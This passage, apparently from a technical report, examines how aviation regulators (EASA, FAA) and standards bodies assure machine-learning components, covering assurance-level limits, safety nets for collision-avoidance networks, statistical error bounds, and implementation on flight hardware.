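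EASA's initial limit is the same for aircraft but stricter for ground systems, where it also excludes AL 3 and SWAL 2. This is odd, because EASA's table of objectives puts level C, AL 3 and SWAL 2 in the same column, so the same objectives apply to all three. The table also has columns for levels A and B, so EASA has already set out what it would require at those levels, although it is not yet willing to accept an application at either.

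The later documents do not appear to remove the limit. According to Halldale, EASA said that NPA 2025-07 sets boundaries by "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and by preventing continuous learning in safety-related systems. EASA did not specify assurance levels by letter in those remarks. A manufacturer could still improve a model in service, but only by retraining it offline and introducing the new version through a controlled change.

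EASA did not list higher assurance levels among the additions when it announced Proposed Issue 03. SAE International and EUROCAE plan a second issue of their standard to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, but they do not mention levels A and B in their published plans for it either. The limit may well remain after the first issue of the standard.

### The argument from limited experience

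EASA says it excludes the highest levels because it has little experience of applying its guidance in operations and because applicants have no accepted means of complying with some of the difficult objectives at those levels. SAE International and EUROCAE similarly present their limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

There is certainly very little experience with approved systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named runway-overrun warning systems as the likely first application, followed by traffic detection. Even if those approvals came on time, there have been only months for faults to appear.

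If EASA accepts no network at level A, nobody will gain experience at that level, so a critic could call the rule circular. Even a hundred level C systems will not show whether the extra work for level A finds the errors it should. But some of what engineers learn at level C would carry over, including whether the operating conditions they specified match those that aircraft meet, how often the checks miss labelling mistakes, and whether the monitors give too many false warnings.

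Engineers can also gain experience with a network without relying on it for safety. The FAA's roadmap treats experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as places to try AI at lower risk. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 03 provides for "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to gather data. For example, a landing aid could process camera images on thousands of approaches with its display switched off, and engineers could then compare its position estimates with the aircraft's recorded track.

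Limited experience is therefore a good reason to start with low levels, but a weaker reason to exclude the highest levels without stating a condition for allowing them. EASA doesn't specify how many systems, flight hours or completed projects would count as enough experience.

### The Collins cruise-level function

The FAA has already worked through how to approve one neural network, Recommended Cruise Level from Collins Aerospace, which suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is small and replaces an algorithm that needed a lot of computing. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that Collins and the FAA chose it as a trial at level D. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, both sides could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence without exposing flights to much risk.

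Collins began by submitting a white paper, which described:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is specified to work
- the training data, how Collins had collected and selected them, and the training process, including the tools and settings
- test results that showed the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

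The FAA assessed this material within its existing certification framework. It then agreed with Collins on a method of compliance, a statement of how the new evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper (project number SP06883WI-Q). The method applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment.

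Collins had to apply all the level D requirements to the network, even though it was only one part of a larger piece of software. Bezzecchi and colleagues similarly interpret EASA's rule against level reduction to mean that an applicant cannot assume a network is less critical just because it is one component of a bigger system.

The case shows that a network can fit into the existing process, but it was an easy case, partly because the network replaced an algorithm, so engineers presumably had correct answers to compare it with. EASA calls such a network a surrogate model and has separate objectives for it, including one on the accuracy of the original. A landing aid has no such original, because nobody has an exact formula for finding a runway in a picture.

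Collins and the FAA also did not need a substitute for structural coverage, because DO-178C does not require applicants to measure it at level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues give no accuracy figures. One of them, Cofer, works for Collins, so their account is partly the applicant's own.

### The missing evidence for levels A and B

EASA does not name the objectives that lack an accepted means of compliance. The bounds on generalisation are an obvious candidate, since MLEAP, EASA's research project on approving machine learning, has been looking for practical ways to demonstrate them. But these bounds also seem to apply at level C, which EASA does not exclude, so they are probably not the only difficulty.

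Structural coverage better explains why the line falls between B and C, although EASA does not make this argument. At level C, DO-178C requires tests that execute every statement in the program. At level B, the tests must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can by itself change the decision's result. Much of the additional testing at A and B consists of these coverage measurements, which reveal almost nothing about a network's weights. An applicant who does not replace them with other evidence has verified the network little more than level C requires.

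Christensen, Stefani and colleagues reach a similar assessment in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). They review earlier work in which researchers have shown that conventional assurance processes can accommodate some learned systems up to level C, including one that classifies runway signs. They consider the standard methods insufficient above that level.

Formal verification might fill the gap. It proves mathematically that a network has a certain property for every input in a region, so engineers do not have to rely on samples. Reluplex, one of the first verification programs, proved ten properties of small networks for avoiding collisions, but its computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Christensen and colleagues cite a later comparison of several methods for the same problem, which found none that was both complete and able to handle large networks.

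This supports EASA's second reason in the case of aircraft, but neither reason explains how EASA treats ground systems. The same objectives apply to an air traffic tool at AL 3 and an airborne item at level C, and the same methods of proof are available for both.

### Safety nets that correct the network

If engineers can't prove that a network is correct, they can surround it with conventional software that limits the damage from its errors. Under EASA's framework, an applicant that has completed the learning assurance and explainability work should then consider whether the remaining risk calls for a dedicated layer of protection. The satellite-based monitor for the landing aid would be one such layer, although it can only detect a bad position, not correct it.

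Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), study a stricter arrangement that does supply the right answer. They use ACAS X, the planned replacement for the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers have already calculated the best advice for each combination of positions, speeds and other conditions, but the results are difficult to store. The raw results take up hundreds of gigabytes, and even a heavily reduced table for horizontal manoeuvres exceeds 2 GB, while a current flight management computer may have 512 MB of memory.

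A neural network can learn to reproduce such a table in a fraction of the space, but it gets some entries wrong. To build a safety net, engineers run the network on every entry in the table and compare its answer with the stored one. Where the two differ, they copy the stored entry into a small second table. In flight, the system uses the small table's answer if it has an entry for the current situation, and the network's answer otherwise.

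The combination therefore agrees with the original table at every entry, however inaccurate the network is. A less accurate network only makes the second table larger. For example, a network that is wrong on 3% of a million entries would need a second table with 30,000 entries.

Christensen and colleagues tested this on HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance. HCAS has five possible outputs: no conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The researchers varied the number and size of the network's layers, the functions its neurons compute and the way it represents the advice. The best balance came from three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons each, with a separate value for each category of advice instead of a single numerical code. These networks were right on at least 97% of the data. The network and its safety net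 together needed almost a thousand times less space than the original table for HCAS, and more than ten times less for VCAS.

In an earlier study of horizontal avoidance that they describe, the networks took up 122 and 218 MB, while the safety nets took up only 162 and 39 kB. The networks matched the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases. For VCAS, by contrast, the table of corrections takes up most of the space.

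The two studies also offer different guarantees. The earlier one divided a reduced version of the problem into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to check the network throughout each box. Christensen and colleagues checked only the points in the table. If the table has entries for distances of 1,000 and 1,100 feet, their check does not cover the network's output at 1,050 feet. A designer could round every measurement to the nearest entry, so that the network never receives an untested input, but would then have to show that the rounding is safe.

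Christensen and colleagues present fully correct output as a requirement of EASA's guidelines. This overstates the guidelines, which call for measured performance, bounds and robustness tests but contain no objective of 100% correctness. Their paper elsewhere describes safety nets as exceeding EASA's requirements, which is more accurate. "Correct" also means only that the output matches the table, so if the designers put the wrong advice in the table, the safety net will reproduce it.

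The method works only where engineers have a complete table of right answers and can test every entry. This is already difficult for collision avoidance, because the full ACAS X systems have up to 10,000 times as many states as the simplified versions. It is impossible for the landing aid, because there are too many possible camera pictures to list. Even a picture of 10 by 10 pixels, each either black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰.

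A safety net does not lower the network's level. For at least 97% of the entries, the network's answer goes to the crew unchecked, so a fault in how the avionics computer runs the network could cause the failure by itself. The network therefore keeps the level of the whole function. For a collision avoidance system whose wrong advice could be catastrophic, that is level A, which EASA excludes.

EASA gives missing evidence as one reason for the exclusion, but the safety net provides some of that evidence. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier certification argument in which the original table serves as the specification, so checking every entry tests every requirement in full. This is stronger evidence than coverage measurements give for most hand-written programs. Engineers would have to repeat the check on the version of the network that runs in the aircraft, because small differences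 in arithmetic can change an answer that was close to the boundary between two. If EASA ever makes an exception for level A or B, a small network that can be checked against a complete table would be a sensible first candidate.

### Systems that might prevent accidents

A more general objection is that the exclusion could lead to deaths. Pilots misjudge landings and fail to see other aircraft, and a network that made some mistakes might still prevent more accidents than it caused. EASA accepts in its 2026 conference paper that some AI applications demonstrably improve safety, and that conventional methods could not achieve some of these improvements. It also insists that AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

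One reply is that many useful systems fit below the limit. A system that warns of a runway overrun can help even at a modest level, as long as the crew does not come to depend on it. The reply is less convincing for traffic detection, because the detector in CoDANN II would normally need level B even if it only advised the pilot. If EASA approves such a product soon, it will presumably have a more limited role or be for small aeroplanes whose rules allow lower levels.

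A better reply is that applicants find it hard to show, before the system enters service, how many accidents a network's own errors would cause. Suppose that ten accidents of a certain kind happen in every 100 million approaches, and that a learned landing aid would prevent six of them. If its own errors caused one accident over the same number of approaches, there would be five fewer accidents overall, but if they caused eight, there would be two more. Unless the evidence can distinguish one from eight, nobody knows whether the aid makes flying safer.

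The objection still has some merit, because an applicant who wanted to show an overall benefit would only need to prove that the aid causes fewer than six accidents in 100 million approaches. That is much easier than proving that it causes fewer than one in a billion, but traditional certification does not take the difference into account.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA proposes to change this in Proposed Issue 03. If an applicant demonstrates a "net safety benefit", a special EASA board could lower the required assurance level by one step, but not for the most catastrophic failure conditions or below a fixed minimum. In Halldale's article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, instead wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system.

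A one-step reduction would matter most to systems like the landing aid, because it would move a hazardous function from level B to level C, which is just within the limit for aircraft. EASA would still have to decide whether an applicant may use the reduction to meet that limit, since a rule meant to reward proven benefits would then also make currently excluded networks eligible.

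## Can an assurance level be turned into a required error rate?

An assurance level contains no failure rate, but anyone with labelled test data can measure how often a trained model is wrong. A regulator might therefore want to require that a level C network make no more than a certain number of errors per hour. SAE International and EUROCAE give reasons both for and against such a limit on a single slide about their draft standard. They describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which suggests setting a numerical limit. They also state that a deployed model is software and is either correct or incorrect, which gives an error rate no obvious role.

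Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that an assurance level and a target failure rate are connected through the severity of the failure condition. An engineer could infer from the target for a major failure condition, 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, that a level C network may fail once in 100,000 hours, but only if the designers have not split a level between components. With an independent monitor, the landing aid's network could be at level C or D, although its function has a target of 10⁻⁷. The network's permitted error rate then has to come from an analysis of the whole design rather than from its level.

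### How a fixed network can have an error rate

After training, the landing aid's network gives the same answer to the same picture every time. Chance enters only through the pictures, because nobody knows in advance which ones the camera will take. Pai therefore defines a model's probability of failure as the combined probability of all the inputs that it gets wrong:

P(failure) = sum of P(*x*) over every input *x* that produces a wrong output

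If low sun affects 2% of approaches, a network that fails on half of those approaches and on no others has a 1% probability of failure per approach. For an operator whose flights mostly arrive around sunset, low sun might affect 10% of approaches, and the same network would fail on 5% of all approaches. The error rate therefore depends on both the network and the conditions in which it is used. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made the same point about conventional programs, noting that an operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

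Hand-written software also has a failure probability in this sense, but it comes from undiscovered faults, and DO-178C offers no guidance on predicting it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the reason: the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets where everything else in the risk assessment has them. The exemption is even harder to defend for a network, because its developers usually know when they deliver it that it makes errors.

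### Hours without a failure

The simplest evidence for a low failure rate is a long run with no failures. If a system fails at a constant rate of *p* per hour, the chance that it gets through *n* hours without a failure is about e^(−*pn*). Testers want a run so long that a system with an unacceptable rate would seldom survive it. They choose a small probability δ for such a lucky survival, set e^(−*pn*) equal to δ, and solve for the number of hours:

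*n* = ln(1/δ) / *p*

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3. The table applies this to the severity targets.

| Severity | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

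This is the best case, because a single failure during the run raises the factor from 3 to about 4.7, and the testers would then need some 470,000 hours for the first row. If the developers retrain the network to remove the error, they can't simply count the earlier hours, because retraining may change every weight. Littlewood and Strigini had the same worry about repairs to ordinary programs. A bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and the only direct way to rule this out is another long run.

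Littlewood and Strigini reached similar figures by Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and updates it on the evidence. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure should give a probability of *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*) to a further *t* hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. The observer must see a billion hours without a failure before giving an even chance to another billion.

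Finding and fixing faults during testing is slow too. In test data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time. That improvement of less than fourfold required almost twelve times as much total running time, which rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units. The faults that cause frequent failures are found and fixed first, and those that remain cause failures more and more rarely.

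The ceiling in the first aviation rules is consistent with this arithmetic, although neither EASA nor the standards committee gives the arithmetic as a reason. A manufacturer could gather the evidence for a major failure condition in about a year by running the system on a fleet's real flights with its display switched off. For a hazardous failure condition, the test would take far longer than the fleet would last.

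### The margin around a measured error

A network that reads camera pictures will make some errors in any large test, so its developers can't offer a clean run. They can measure the average error on *n* samples and work out how far the true average might lie above it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives a limit. If the samples are independent and each counts as 0 (right) or 1 (wrong), the chance that the true error exceeds the measured error by more than ε is at most e^(−2*n*ε²). Setting this equal to δ gives:

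*n* = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, the testers need 3 / (2 × 0.01²), or about 15,000 samples. Because the margin ε is squared, halving it takes four times as many samples. A margin of 10⁻⁵ would take 15 billion, which is 50,000 times as many as a clean run needs to bound the error rate at 10⁻⁵. The formula is therefore useful for error rates of a few per cent but impractical for rare events.

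EASA's objective on generalisation calls for a statement of this kind from a level C applicant. If a network is right in 99% of 10,000 test cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points, so the network's true accuracy is at least 97.8% with 95% confidence. This bound is conservative because it holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. A calculation specific to right-or-wrong results puts the true error below about 1.2%, instead of 2.2%.

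The formula holds only for a model that the developers fixed before they looked at the test data. If they try 1,000 candidate networks on the same test set and keep the best, the winner may only have been lucky. To allow for this, they must replace ln(1/δ) with ln(1,000/δ), which raises the required sample from 15,000 to about 50,000. The correction is much larger if they measure error on the training data, because the training program in effect chooses among all the networks it could have produced. By the same reasoning, a network with 100,000 32-bit weights would need about 11 billion examples. Theorists have methods that need fewer.

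### Independent samples, same conditions

Both formulas assume that the samples are independent and drawn from the same distribution of conditions as flights in service. Neither assumption is easy to satisfy in aviation.

At ten pictures a second, a camera produces 15,000 pictures in 25 minutes, but they are weak evidence because each is nearly a copy of the one before. If the 15,000 pictures come from 100 approaches, and errors within each approach tend to occur together, the testers may have little more than 100 independent samples. With *n* = 100, the margin is 12 percentage points instead of one. Even the approaches are not fully independent if they all took place at one airport in one week.

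The second assumption fails whenever the mix of conditions changes. If 2% of the approaches in a test had low sun, the margin is valid for operators with the same share of low sun, but it doesn't protect an operator who regularly lands at sunset. Pai therefore wants the operational design domain to include how often each condition occurs as well as the range of conditions. The mix can also drift after approval, for example when an airline opens new routes, and the calculated margin does not change to reflect this.

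An average error rate can also hide failures concentrated in one condition. Suppose 1% of the test approaches were to a runway with unusual markings, and the network failed on all of those and no others. The measured error rate would be only 1%, but a crew based at that airport would get a wrong position on every landing there. More samples of the same mix would only confirm the 1%. The testers would have to set a separate limit for each kind of runway and collect thousands of samples to check each one.

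### From a wrong picture to a hazardous approach

The landing aid's target is set per flight hour, but its developers measure errors per picture. To convert between them, engineers need to know how many approaches there are per flight hour, how many picture errors it takes to cause a system error, and how often the monitor misses that error. Here too, they can't count the pilot's eyesight as a safeguard.

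If each flight lasts two hours and ends with one approach, the hazardous target of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour becomes 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach. Suppose the network is wrong on 1% of pictures, and the filter behind it passes on a wrong position only after ten wrong pictures in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is far better than the target. If the network has the same measured error but the errors are fully dependent, so that one wrong picture guarantees that the next nine are wrong too, the probability is 10⁻², which is 50,000 times worse than the target.

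The values in the middle of the table come from a simple model in which the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous picture was wrong.

| Chance of an error straight after an error | Chance that ten particular pictures are all wrong |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 30% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 50% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 90% | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| 100% (fully dependent) | 10⁻² |

At 30%, the design would just meet the target if only one set of ten pictures mattered. A one-minute approach contains almost 600 overlapping sets, so the real limit is lower. The view hardly changes in a tenth of a second, so whatever confused the network in one picture is probably still there in the next, and a figure near 90% seems more likely than one near 30%. Reducing the network's error rate from 1% to 0.5% would halve the result in the lower rows, while a change in the correlation can change it by many orders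 of magnitude.

A safer method is to treat each approach as one sample and count the approaches on which the filtered position was dangerously wrong. This needs no assumption about the pictures within an approach. But the testers would need 15 million approaches without a dangerous error to demonstrate an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach at 95% confidence.

The satellite-based monitor makes the task manageable. If it misses one wrong position in 1,000, and its misses are unrelated to the network's errors, the network can be dangerously wrong on up to 2 × 10⁻⁴ of approaches and still meet the requirement. The run of approaches needed without a dangerous error shrinks to 15,000, which a small fleet could record in a few months. This reduction depends on the monitor being independent and on the figure of one in 1,000. That figure can account for bad satellite reception and broken hardware,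 but not for mistakes in the monitor's code, because the standard methods don't provide a rate for such mistakes.

### Pai's braking alert

Pai, of the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center, did this conversion from the top down for a system that alerts pilots to No Entry signs during taxiing. A network looks for the signs in images from a forward-facing camera, and the crew gets an alert when downstream software confirms one. The pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so the safety assessment classes a failed alert as minor. Pai took the system and most of its numbers from a case study by Dmitriev and colleagues (2024), including a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour from FAA guidance for small aeroplanes.

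A fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine to cause an unwanted event, divides that target among the parts of the system. The network and its surrounding software are allowed 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per flight. A flight encounters two such signs on average, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000.

The next step is to work out how many pictures the system can use to spot the sign. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers about 46 metres while the pilot takes three seconds to react, then about 20 metres while braking at 6 m/s². If the network can first be expected to detect the sign at 85 metres, that leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The design uses 12 pictures in this time, which implies about ten a second.

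Pai then requires the software to confirm a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 pictures. The system misses the sign when the network misses it in 7 or more. If the network misses each picture independently with probability *q*, the binomial formula gives the chance of this:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, *i*) *qⁱ* (1 − *q*)¹²⁻*ⁱ*, for *i* from 7 to 12

The result equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *q* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1. A network that misses one picture in ten could then be part of a system that misses about one sign in 20,000, a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

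The gap between 0.124 and 0.1 also determines the size of the test. Pai takes half of it, 0.012, as the permitted margin, and 0.001 as the probability δ of exceeding that margin. Pai's margin applies in both directions, so the formula uses ln(2/δ) instead of ln(1/δ) and gives 26,393 independent samples.

Pai admits that the pictures are not independent. If the network either detected a sign in all 12 pictures or missed it in all 12, a miss rate of 0.1 per picture would mean missing one sign in ten, 500 times the permitted rate. Pai argues that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify the finished system on realistic sequences of pictures without relying on it.

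This defence holds for the requirement on whole signs but not for the one on single pictures. A network can be shown on 26,393 samples to meet the limit of 0.1 per picture and still miss far too many signs. The test that matters is whether the system confirms the sign in each encounter, and showing a miss rate no higher than 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 encounters without a miss. The limit per picture is still useful as a design goal that developers can check early and easily.

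Pai calls the method initial and leaves out false alarms and confusion between signs, which makes the requirements too optimistic. The paper contains no trained network and no test results. Following the usual practice, Pai leaves mistakes in conventional software out of the fault tree, but includes a probability for the network's errors. The total therefore covers the network and random hardware failures, and the assurance level has to cover the rest. This may be the most workable way to relate assurance levels to error rates, and Pai expects regulators to require both for learned components.

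### The FAA's six characteristics

The FAA also wants numbers about the model. Its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". According to its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, this is because the systems get their performance from learning, without the engineering principles that guide an ordinary design.

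At a series of technical meetings with industry, the agency described six engineering characteristics of a trained model, which Bezzecchi and colleagues list:

- precision: how closely the model's output agrees with the expected output in the data used to build it
- behaviour: what the model does with inputs inside its operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended)
- expected error: a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions
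- level of confidence: a statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is
- sensitivity: how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- data completeness: whether the data cover all the valid input values

An applicant would set requirements for each characteristic and then provide evidence that the deployed system meets them. For the landing aid, the expected error might be the average distance between the calculated and true runway positions, and the sensitivity might be how far the calculated position moves when the picture gets slightly brighter.

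The list lacks the rule that Pai supplies for deriving the permitted error from the severity of a failure. It also defines unintended behaviour more narrowly than the usual definition, which is behaviour that no requirement specifies. For example, a false alarm on every normal landing would count as an error of the intended behaviour, because it happens inside the operational design domain.

The FAA's complaint that ED-324 puts the development process ahead of the installed model follows from this approach. In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, Pham (2025), the agency's chief scientific adviser on machine learning, makes the developers of the training software responsible for learning assurance and the developers of the model responsible for its behaviour. EASA defines learning assurance much more broadly, to include showing that the finished constituent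 meets its requirements and generalises. Part of the disagreement over process and product is therefore about what "learning assurance" means.

### Combining process evidence with test evidence

Littlewood and Strigini doubted that good practice could justify a claim of 10⁻⁹, though supporters of process-based assurance can argue that it must, because testing will never reach that figure. If an organisation has used a method *n* times and every product met its reliability target, an observer with no prior opinion should expect the next one to succeed with probability (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one in 12 chance of falling short. Few organisations know whether their past products met such targets.

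The two kinds of evidence can be combined, starting from the doubt of one in 12. If a faulty product would fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, it would survive 300,000 hours of testing only one time in 20. If the product does survive, Bayes' rule reduces the doubt to about one in 220, which is lower than the record or the test could justify alone. But if a faulty product would fail at 10⁻⁸ per hour, it would almost certainly survive the same test, and the doubt would stay at about one in 12. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining evidence helps, but not enough to demonstrate the most extreme targets.

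Looking back almost two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, added an important distinction for networks. Good practice consists of avoiding, finding and removing faults, so it is evidence that a program may have no faults, but not direct evidence that a program with faults fails less often than a given rate. Engineers can realistically hope that a short hand-written program has no faults, but they cannot hope this of a network that got 1% of its test pictures wrong, unless they can check and correct every possible answer, as in the collision avoidance tables.

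Process evidence for a network therefore has to support the assumptions behind the test results. Records of how the developers collected and separated the data can show whether somebody copied test pictures into the training set or left out the winter flights. The formulas can't detect either problem. Littlewood and Strigini noted that as computers made very long tests practical, the trustworthiness of the test equipment and reference answers became the more important limit. If one label in 1,000 is wrong in the test data, no number of samples will support a claimed error rate of 10⁻⁵, and a stronger claim requires better labelling.

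The FAA demands evidence about the deployed model, which neither the formulas nor the data records address. The 15,000 approaches count as evidence for the installed network only if the testers ran them on that version or can show that converting the network for the aircraft's computer made no material difference.

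## How do the integral processes change when the design is learned from data?

Test results are useful only if engineers know which photographs, which training run and which version of the network produced them. The integral processes keep track of this. In a conventional project they cover requirements and code, but for a learned design they must also cover photographs, labels, training settings and the conversion of the network for the aircraft's computer.

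### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. Down the left side, they break the system's requirements into requirements for smaller and smaller parts. At the bottom they write the code, and up the right side they test each part, and then each combination of parts, against the matching requirements. A learned design doesn't fit the V well because much of it comes from data, and because engineers have to build the model twice, first on a training computer and then on the one in the aircraft.

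EASA therefore draws the process as a W, which is two Vs side by side. In the first V, engineers specify, train and test a model on the ground. In the second, they convert it to run on the aircraft and test it again. The ordinary V for the rest of the system continues above both. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2025) traces the shape to an older software method in which testers started work alongside the programmers instead of after them.

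The committee behind ED-324 has a similar life cycle. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compares the committee's planned objectives with existing standards and guidelines from several industries. Only three covered more than half of the objectives.

The work starts with requirements for the constituent. For the landing aid, these might limit the position error at each distance from the runway. Engineers also define the constituent's operating conditions, which EASA calls the operational design domain. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain. Christensen and colleagues explain that the constituent's domain can be wider than the system's. If pilots may use the aid from 3 kilometres, engineers might train the network on pictures from up to 4 kilometres, so that 3 kilometres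 is not at the edge of the training data.

Data management comes next. The team uses the domain to work out what data it needs, such as how many approaches to fly with the sun low ahead and how accurately to mark the runway corners. It then collects, labels and cleans the pictures, and divides them into a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for comparing candidate networks, and a test set for the final measurement. The validation set is unrelated to the validation of requirements.

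Before training, the team records the type of network, the training method, the measure of error and the settings. After training, it tests the model on the test set and examines how the output changes when the pictures get noisier or darker. If the model fails, the team may have to collect more data.

The second V begins when engineers implement the trained model as software or hardware for the aircraft. They verify this implementation on the aircraft's computer, join it to the cropping, filtering and display software, and test the whole system against its original requirements. EASA also wants people who did not do the work to check the data and the learning records, a step it calls independent data and learning verification.

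### Why a model changes on flight hardware

Two computers can get different answers from the same weights because they round numbers differently. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits can get either 100 or 101 when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4, depending on the order. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and the same happens when it adds the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real processors keep many more digits, but a large network needs millions of additions, and the training software, the compiler and the processor can all affect their order.

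Engineers also shrink models to save memory and time, for example by storing numbers as 8-bit integers from −128 to 127. The sum 127 + 1 is then out of range, and the result depends on how the processor handles overflow.

An applicant could repeat every test on the aircraft's computer or reproduce the training software's arithmetic bit for bit. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, looked for a less demanding option in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*. They call the converted version of the trained model the target model. It preserves the trained model's semantics if it implements that model's agreed description and still meets every accuracy limit that the trained model met.

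Their method relies on a simple inequality:

error of target model ≤ error of trained model + difference between the two models

One of Valot and colleagues' networks estimates an aircraft's weight. Its average error on 4,288 test samples was 0.053, and the limit was 0.07, which leaves a margin of 0.017. If the target model's output never differs from the trained model's by more than 0.017, the target model's average error must also be within the limit. Valot and colleagues repeat this calculation for each measure of accuracy and keep the smallest margin, which was 0.008 for this network. The engineers who convert the model then only have to compare the two models' outputs, without knowing the true weight of any aircraft.

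The researchers tried this on the weight estimator and on a network that estimates the loads on an aircraft. The table gives the largest difference they found between the trained and target models, and their verdict.

| Number format of the target model | Weight estimator (allowance 0.008) | Load estimator (allowance 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass |
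| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 16-bit floating point with fewer digits (BF16) | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

Two verdicts in the last column are puzzling, because 0.01 is below the allowance of 0.015. The printed figures may be cut off after one digit. The 32-bit results are clear, since the differences were less than a ten-thousandth of the allowance. Only the 32-bit versions ran on the embedded processor, while the shorter formats ran on an ordinary server. Neither network takes images as input, so these results don't show whether the method works on something like the landing aid.

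The guarantee also requires that the difference never exceed the limit. Valot and colleagues measured the largest difference on the test samples, and another input might produce a larger one. They suggest that future work could prove the limit or bound the probability of exceeding it. They read EASA's objective IMP-08 as confining this check to the test set, which they think may be neither sufficient nor appropriate.

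The conversion tools also caused problems. The researchers described their models in ONNX, a widely used open format, but its definitions of some operations lack critical details and do not cover numbers that are too large. They had to alter the exported models before the code generators could process them. None of the generators supported the main operation in the weight estimator, so the researchers rebuilt that network by hand.

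### Inputs, outputs and evidence for each process

When the design is learned from data, engineers assign assurance levels much as before, and requirements capture also includes requirements for data. The table shows how ARP4754's other six integral processes apply to the landing aid.

| Process | Input | Output | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment | Failure conditions and the network's measured errors | Error limits, monitors and restrictions on use | Analysis of errors in each condition |
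| Validation | System requirements and plans for how pilots will use the aid | Confirmed operational design domain and data requirements | Specialists' reviews and comparison with flight records |
| Verification | Data sets, trained model and target model | A result for each requirement | Label checks, test results, generalisation bounds and robustness results |
| Configuration management | Data, labels, weights, settings, random seeds and tools | An identified baseline for each model | A record of rebuilding the model from its baseline |
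| Process assurance | Plans and work records | A list of departures from the plans | Access logs and audits of the test data |
| Liaison with the authority | Proposed domain, data plan and measures of accuracy | An agreed method of compliance | A written agreement |

Safety engineers must revisit their assessment after training, because they don't know where the network makes errors until then. If the network sometimes mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway, the aid could guide a pilot towards other aircraft, a hazard that the first assessment may have missed.

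Validation becomes harder because an omission from the operational design domain carries through to every later step. If nobody lists wet runways as a condition, nobody will collect pictures of them, and the test set will not reveal the gap. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for defining the domain. For airborne collision avoidance, the method produced a more detailed domain than others had defined for the same use. More detail makes omissions less likely, but it doesn't prove that the domain is complete.

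Verification now starts with the data, before there is a model to test. A second person might mark the runway corners in a sample of pictures without seeing the first labels, so that the team can estimate how often the labels are wrong. The same checks have to cover the test set.

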